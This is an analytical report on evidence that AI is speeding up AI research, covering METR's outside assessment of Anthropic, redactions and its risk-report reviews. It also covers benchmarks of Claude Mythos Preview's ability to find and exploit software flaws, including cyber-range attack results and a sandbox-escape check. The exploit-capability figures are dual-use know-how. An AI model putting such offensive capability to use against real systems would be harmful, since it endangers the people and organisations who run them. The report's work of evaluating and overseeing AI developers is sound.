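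Asking the same question repeatedly could still show a trend, even if every answer is too high. METR's respondents estimated the value gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, but they gave both answers in 2026, so the earlier figure relies on memory. METR's trial had measured a slowdown around March 2025, though among different people.

Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent in METR's survey would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month's access. OpenAI's November update of *Research acceleration* reports that the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, for three months of access to coding agents. The news site Infobae adds that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024 (*OpenAI reveló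 que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026).

These answers show enthusiasm, but respondents did not have to act on them. METR suggests actually taking away access for a month from some respondents, chosen with a known probability. A developer that did this with an unreleased model would be running a trial as well as a survey, because it could also measure how much work its staff completed without the model.

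### Records of delegated work

Usage records don't depend on people's memories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company analyses its own usage records. An AI classifier reads the records of staff members' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and looks for evidence of success. The analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In this report, a task could count as a success even if a person helped, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

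The November update reports the success rate for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress on real work, but success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

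Because of these differences, the average success rate can rise even if the agents do not improve. If half the tasks are monitoring and half are the efficiency code, the overall rate is 52%. If staff learn to delegate more of the easy work and monitoring grows to 70% of tasks, the rate rises to 63%. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its gain. The average can also understate improvement, since people who trust a better model may give it harder tasks. To separate changes in the agents from changes in delegation, OpenAI could report success rates for a fixed mix of tasks each month.

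The records also leave out work that nobody delegates. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced. Narayanan expects people to hand over whatever they can specify as a task and to keep the work in between, which is hard to define but essential. If so, even a 100% success rate on delegated tasks would not mean that research could run without people. Google reached a compatible conclusion about Argon. The contents list of its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives two main findings: "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and automation of some components with people still involved.

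Heavy use of a model is weaker evidence than success with it. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. This figure measures what goes into research, and a researcher who makes ten failed attempts uses agents more than a researcher who succeeds the first time.

Everyday use can also raise doubts about the benchmark scores a company publishes at launch. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon for coding, research and writing, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. The Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, relays a Bloomberg report that some employees questioned whether the model's benchmark scores matched what it could do. They complained that its coding was uneven, particularly on websites and apps, while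 other staff thought Google had caught up with its rivals. A success rate measured over thousands of sessions would be more informative than a few anonymous opinions on either side.

Readers would also need separate figures for an unreleased model to judge it, because OpenAI's published averages are monthly and its staff may have used several models in the same month.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

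In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculated an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes for the work of OpenAI's staff and 9 minutes for that of Google's. Estimates from benchmarks were about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

The figures for OpenAI are roughly reproducible. Naam starts from an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview and the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. His earlier conversion of Anthropic's index puts Astra about six points above Mythos Preview. That gives 1.2 doublings, so Astra's estimated horizon is about 9.2 hours.

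For the real work, a curve of the kind METR uses can be drawn through OpenAI's two October success rates, placing each at the middle of its range of task lengths on a doubling scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The curve crosses 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's result is partly luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards for faulty tasks and tools and this curve includes no such adjustment. The 16-minute figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the data.

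The gap depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. If we treat METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview as its actual horizon, the same rule gives Astra a 50% horizon of about 37 hours, 17 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records. At 80%, the ratio is about twice as large. The success rate in OpenAI's records falls more slowly as tasks get longer, probably because real tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones.

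Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly depends even more on the choice of 80%. In curves through OpenAI's March and October figures, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. The benchmark-based horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at 14 ECI points a year, so the gap at 50% is widening only slowly. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, and Naam also found slow growth at 80%. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones, which matters to an employer who can't check all their work.

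The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A multiple of 33 is more precise than the data allow.

### How much of the gap is real

Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when a researcher asks for something impossible or a tool crashes. If a fifth of all tasks failed this way, even a perfect model could not exceed 80% success, so an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such failures. Naam allows for them in his 16-minute figure and says the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

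Differences in human speed could matter more. METR timed skilled programmers who often did not know the particular code or problem. Someone who knows them may need only a tenth of the time, according to the estimate Naam cites. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR also considered a tenfold error in its absolute figures when projecting the trend. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an expert colleague would take, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale. It is unclear whether the classifier does this, because OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take".

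The effect of both explanations can be calculated from the simple curve for October and a benchmark estimate of nine hours:

| Tasks that fail regardless of the model | 80% horizon on the rest | Gap if both scales use the same human speed | Gap if OpenAI's scale assumes people 3 times as fast | Gap if it assumes people 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33 times | 11 times | 3 times |
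| 10% | 26 minutes | 21 times | 7 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 12 times | 4 times | 1.2 times |

The gap almost disappears under the most generous assumptions. Naam is right that a tenfold difference in speed cannot explain a 33-fold gap alone, but combined with a fairly high rate of unavoidable failures, it nearly could. The records show that a nine-hour horizon on a benchmark can't be read as nine hours of a company's own work. They don't establish that benchmarks overstate ability 33-fold, because nobody has published the measurements needed to choose a row or a column of the table.

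Staff may also delegate vaguer work than the benchmark contains. Lee notes that real tasks often depend on other people and that the tasks' goals can change along the way. The forum essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task, so short horizons for some real work should be unsurprising. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, reports that METR rated its own tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. This finding fits the growth of OpenAI's 50% horizon better than the growth of its 80% horizon.

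If vagueness explains the gap, then METR measured its own tasks correctly. The gap would still matter to anyone who wants to know how much research a model can take over, because research includes vague tasks too.

OpenAI could test these explanations with about a hundred tasks from its records. It could randomly assign half the tasks to its own researchers and half to outside programmers to compare their speed. It could then run the same model on every task twice, once with the original request and once with clear instructions and working tools. The improvement would show how many failures came from poor instructions or tools rather than from the model.

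## What outside evaluators can learn inside a developer

Only OpenAI could run that experiment on its own records, and readers would have to accept its account of the result. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's data can reduce this dependence. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment covers AI research at one company, not effects on the wider economy.

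### What METR could see

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed METR test scores for models it had never released, with sample tasks and answers. It also shared figures for the computing power used to train models, estimates of how much more efficient its algorithms had become, staff numbers and counts of merged code. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's summary of the data, also lists internal staff surveys, spending on AI agents and documents about research that AI had done on its own. About 15 interviews with key staff covered a wide, predefined set of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

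Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for information. Halfway through the evaluation, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. As in its other evaluations, METR took no payment, and it used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

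Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR could examine Anthropic's scores and sample tasks, but it couldn't rerun a test with a different harness or search fresh runs for cheating. It still depended largely on Anthropic to know whether the scores were sound.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

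METR's argument starts with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was close to the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic reported in the spring, the new rate is about 26 points a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

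This estimate relies on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. To put such models on the same timeline as released ones, METR used the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Announcement dates are less reliable because a company can move them by a month or two for commercial reasons.

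Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could describe Mythos as a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent small model, put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. By September, Anthropic's internal scores apparently showed signs of a new, steeper trend, though there were few signs of it in Epoch's public scores.

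The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is spread among benchmark tasks, which affects the spacing of the whole scale. If the hardest tasks are further apart than METR assumed, a model that solves them has advanced further, so recent progress looks faster. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

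The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

Some of the acceleration could also come from Anthropic catching up, since it closed much of its four-point gap to the best model on Epoch's index during 2025. That progress is real, but it can't continue once the gap is closed. If catching up accounted for four of the past year's 26 points, and points on the two indexes are roughly the same size, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

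| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 report | 1.7 | Index scores, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores, with those models |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | Index scores, fitted in other ways |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Index scores, with other companies' models |
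| METR, overall conclusion | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | Judgement from all the evidence, including evidence that readers can't see |

Most of the METR staff on the project shared the overall conclusion. It applies only to "well-specified tasks", the kind that benchmarks contain, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, lists reasons the finding could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, but it has also sometimes risen more slowly than real-world effects.

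### More computing power, more people, or AI

Test scores can show that progress has sped up, but finding the cause takes other evidence. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that compute did not start growing faster, though readers can't repeat that check. Anthropic did keep adding training compute, and METR ruled out only a faster rate of increase.

This finding means that other inputs must have improved a great deal. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth in effective scale. If computing power still only triples, everything else has to contribute a factor of 27, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. The same calculation gives 1.6 years at METR's low figure of 1.3 and five years at its high figure of 3. The real split between computing power and algorithms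 may differ, but whatever it is, everything else has to speed up more than the total does.

Hiring could explain some of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. More computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, could also have contributed. A company whose revenue had more than tripled in one quarter could presumably pay for more of both. If staff and experiment compute grew fast enough, progress could accelerate even if AI contributed nothing.

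METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It had data on staff numbers and on who had contributed to which advances, so it could weigh hiring against AI with far more information than an outsider has. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the acceleration came from AI. If other causes started the acceleration and AI took over later, we can't work out which mattered more from the date the trend steepened.

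The interviews provide a plausible mechanism. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. In this example, AI is still helping people rather than working autonomously. According to the Associated Press report carried by KSL, METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

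METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. This is one of its weakest conclusions. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

### Twelve times as productive

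In October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that. Both figures come from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up one person doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon but still wait weeks for a training run, and some of the extra experiments will fail. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold figure from April literally. On that reading, Anthropic should be equally willing to keep its AI or to trade it for technical staff who do four hours of work in every hour, including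 meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain that large very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain would be even less likely.

The polls also conflict with Anthropic's April estimate that it would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain to double its overall progress. By that estimate, even a true 12-fold gain would not double progress. If METR is right that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause, the April estimate was too high. METR reports that surveys and interviews are consistent with a doubling, but answers this hard to interpret would probably also have been consistent with a 1.3-fold or threefold increase.

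Code output can be counted directly, without anyone having to estimate it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His result assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. It also covers only what a researcher produces and doesn't show how much that output improves models.

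### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

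Readers can therefore see the index estimate and its range, but they have to take METR's word on training compute, bottlenecks and much of the case for AI as the main cause. Believing METR is honest is not enough, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it. Another competent team might have read the same documents and settled on 1.4, or concluded that AI caused half the acceleration.

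Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

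His argument is convincing for methods, because a competitor that learned which change to training produced a gain could copy it. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as how fast algorithms improved in total, which show that a gain is possible but not how to get it. These figures might still help a competitor decide where to invest. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, had a commercial interest in the decision.

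Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had described the general problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Auditors can sign off a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to keep them. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure loss-of-control risk, so others need to see the evidence to debate the method. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report, but he wants the US Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

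METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to choose its words carefully.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Access can change an outside evaluator's conclusion, as two METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate. The first review, from May 2026, covered the automated research section of the February report. Anthropic argued there that the risk was very low that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. A survey of Anthropic's staff was an important part of the argument.

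METR found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A larger problem was that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before replacing researchers. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

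Anthropic's case also relied on internal test suites and monitoring that readers could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

The second review, published in November with the acceleration assessment, covered the August risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

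A value of 1.97 is below 2, so the public sentence was not false. But the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than the 0.03 gap. Readers of the public version also could not know that Anthropic was so close to the threshold or considered a crossing plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

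### Has Anthropic reached its threshold?

Cotra went further than the review. Mowshowitz quotes her view that the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. METR's factor of two and the doubling in that threshold are measured against different baselines. METR compares the present rate with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the company's fastest earlier rate.

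On METR's central figures, progress is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the ratio between the two is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, overall progress would need to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to reach a ratio of two. That speed would not surprise METR, so Anthropic may have met the requirement, but an observed doubling has not been established. The calculation adds the effects of AI and other causes, but these probably interact. It is hard to assess whether progress is also twice as fast as Anthropic's earlier record, because METR suspects the baseline was unusually slow.

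The policy also allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. That standard is much easier to meet for a company whose progress is accelerating and whose evaluators have found no clear bottleneck, and it makes Cotra's reading easier to defend. Anthropic used this provision in its filing of 10 November, five days after METR published.

In his post of 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy. The most useful number would be Anthropic's estimate of how fast it would progress without AI, published with the method behind it. The threshold depends on that rate, and METR's 80% is the only public figure from which anyone can derive it.

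### Access, publication rights and timing

METR worked with Anthropic under three different sets of terms in the autumn of 2026:

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Any part, or the whole review |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Any information not already public |
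| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but did not use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only one document. In the acceleration assessment, METR saw far more sensitive material but had to leave most of the best evidence out of its published account. Wider access gives an evaluator a better-informed opinion, but without stronger publication rights, the evaluator may be able to share little more than that opinion with readers.

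CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* adds that they can comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, and that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. METR is so far the only evaluator with such access. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, make narrow checks and need permission to publish.

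Under these terms, METR should be able to publish a total for algorithmic progress, because the total reveals no particular design. But if Anthropic decides that such totals fall under the exception for model architecture, the next assessment could be as hard to check as the last. The two could avoid that dispute by agreeing, before the work starts, on a short list of figures to publish whatever they turn out to be. The list could include each internal model's index score, the date when staff got access to it, and the annual growth in research staff and training compute.

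Even with good terms, an outside judgement can come too late. METR's correction of the August report appeared 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it concerned. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

Amodei's new rule, under which staff wait before using a frontier model to improve later ones, would give evaluators time to work. METR's assessment took 78 days, which would fit within the 90 days at the top of Amodei's recommended range but not within the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. In two weeks, a team already working inside the company could still run the new model on a fixed set of tasks, add its score to the trend and publish the result before staff began using the model to improve the next one.

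## Restricted release: the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

In a restricted release, outside organisations use the model on their own systems, sometimes months before the public can. By contrast, evaluators mostly run prepared tasks, even when they work inside the developer's offices. The best-documented restricted release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software.

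Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

The targets were real, so this evidence comes closer than a benchmark score to showing a practical effect. But Anthropic picked the partners, and many of them have security teams that few hospitals or small firms could match. The free credits also encouraged the partners to search much more code than usual. Most of the early reports came from Anthropic or from organisations that had accepted its credits.

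### Anthropic's claims in April

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working method for misusing it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are different skills, and an attack needs both. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills but gave much better evidence for the leap in building exploits.

The evidence that Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws consists mainly of examples and totals. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library. It also reports that the model found thousands of other serious flaws. Contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Nobody had known about these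 flaws, so the model can't have memorised them. But the examples don't show that an older model would have missed them.

For some of the unpatched flaws it could not yet describe, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document's text that changes if the text changes. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April. Outsiders still had to wait to do this, because Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and disclosing its details.

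Anthropic compared its models' ability to write exploits by giving each one 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered in an old version of the Firefox browser, and 250 attempts to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (72.4%) and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

Another internal test ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases and the second level in about 100. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at those two levels, two to four times as many, depending on whether Opus's counts overlap. Mythos Preview reached the top level, where the model takes full control of the program, in ten cases, and Opus in none. Mythos Preview's lead was therefore much clearer in exploiting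 flaws than in finding them.

### The simulated networks

The first detailed independent results came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on two of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The Last Ones imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial site.

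In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Model | The Last Ones, complete attacks | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
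| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About the same as the first Mythos version | None |

Ten attempts are very few. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would split them 6 to 3, or more unevenly, over a third of the time. But the newer version also completed attacks on Cooling Tower, which no other model had done, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. They have no human defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. An external test in Anthropic's system card supports this caution, because an early version of the model found no new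 way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running software).

### How new was it?

Within days of the launch, Newport argued that Mythos Preview continued an old trend. He cited the hundreds of flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found and a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Many news reports suggested that AI hacking began in April, and he is right that it did not. But we can't tell from the earlier results alone how much Mythos Preview improved on previous models.

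Newport saw steady progress in the sixteen-point gain on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored about 83% and Opus 4.6 about 67%. In this benchmark, a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to reproduce the resulting crash, so it doesn't test whether the model can find a flaw unaided or build a complete exploit. The failure rate also fell by about half. CyberGym could not have shown a much larger jump, because some of its descriptions are too vague for any model to follow.

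The Firefox result has a more serious weakness, which Anthropic itself disclosed. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them and reran the test, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card. The 250 attempts mostly measured how reliably the model could exploit those two bugs, so 72.4% is not the chance that it could exploit any given browser flaw.

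Mythos Preview kept a weaker lead after the change. It still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, about the same as before, while Opus 4.6 did so in 7.6%. The task also required recognising the two most useful bugs among 50 groups of crashes. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four bugs and Opus 4.6 only one. Newport also reports a security researcher's objection that the test had switched off some of Firefox's normal protections. That limits what the test shows about attacks on real users, though every model had the same advantage.

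AISLE, a security start-up, ran the tests in which small, cheap models recognised some of the showcased flaws. It gave the models the faulty function, often with a hint about what to look for, and acknowledged that the results were therefore an upper bound on what the models could do in a full search. It argued that good software around a model can narrow the search in the same way. Anthropic's system does some of this by assigning each copy of the model to one file.

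A file is still much more to search than one function with a hint. To support AISLE's argument, someone would have to give the small models thousands of functions, most of them without flaws, and count the false alarms, because a model that calls everything suspicious would recognise every showcased flaw but be useless for finding new ones.

### GPT-5.5 and the version problem

In early May, a comparison with GPT-5.5 seemed to settle the matter. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public cybersecurity results and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend, compared with 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and the two were also almost level on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth to a quarter as much per token (a small unit of text that AI companies charge for), so it might have performed better for a fixed sum.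 It was also available to the public, and no catastrophe had followed.

Most of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners had a stronger one from the start. Readers who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were right about the early version. Some tests had also become too easy to show a difference between the two models. Six of AISI's short tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six, while GPT-5.5 solved five, and also the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

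Two harder benchmarks appeared later in May. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results from both:

- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and leaves standard protections on. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21 of them. No other model did so even once with the same harness, although one managed two with its own software.
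- ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with protections off and a limit of two hours per attempt. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

Anthropic ran the Claude models in both tests, though academic researchers had built the benchmarks and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. ExploitBench's protections also answer part of the objection to the Firefox test. However, the flaws it uses were already public. OpenAI later found that its own models did much worse on recent flaws than on the original set, so Mythos Preview's score may partly reflect what was in its training data.

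Anthropic's third test reduces this problem by using 12 real thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, in a simulation with eight tries at each. But 12 cases is a small sample, and Anthropic helped create the benchmark.

### Epoch's estimate for exploits

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners used was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5,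 as the sceptics had found.

A lead of 7 months is much larger than Mythos Preview's lead on general capability, which was roughly one month over the trend for all companies. It also matters for planning defences, because it removes half a year of expected preparation time. The interval is wide because few hard tests existed. Much of the gain came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's smart-contract test, so mistakes in a few of these could shift the estimate.

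Nearly all the benchmarks in the index test attacks, and most of them test exploiting flaws. Epoch found no benchmark for spotting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so for that skill it looked at what had happened at the partners.

### Counting the flaws

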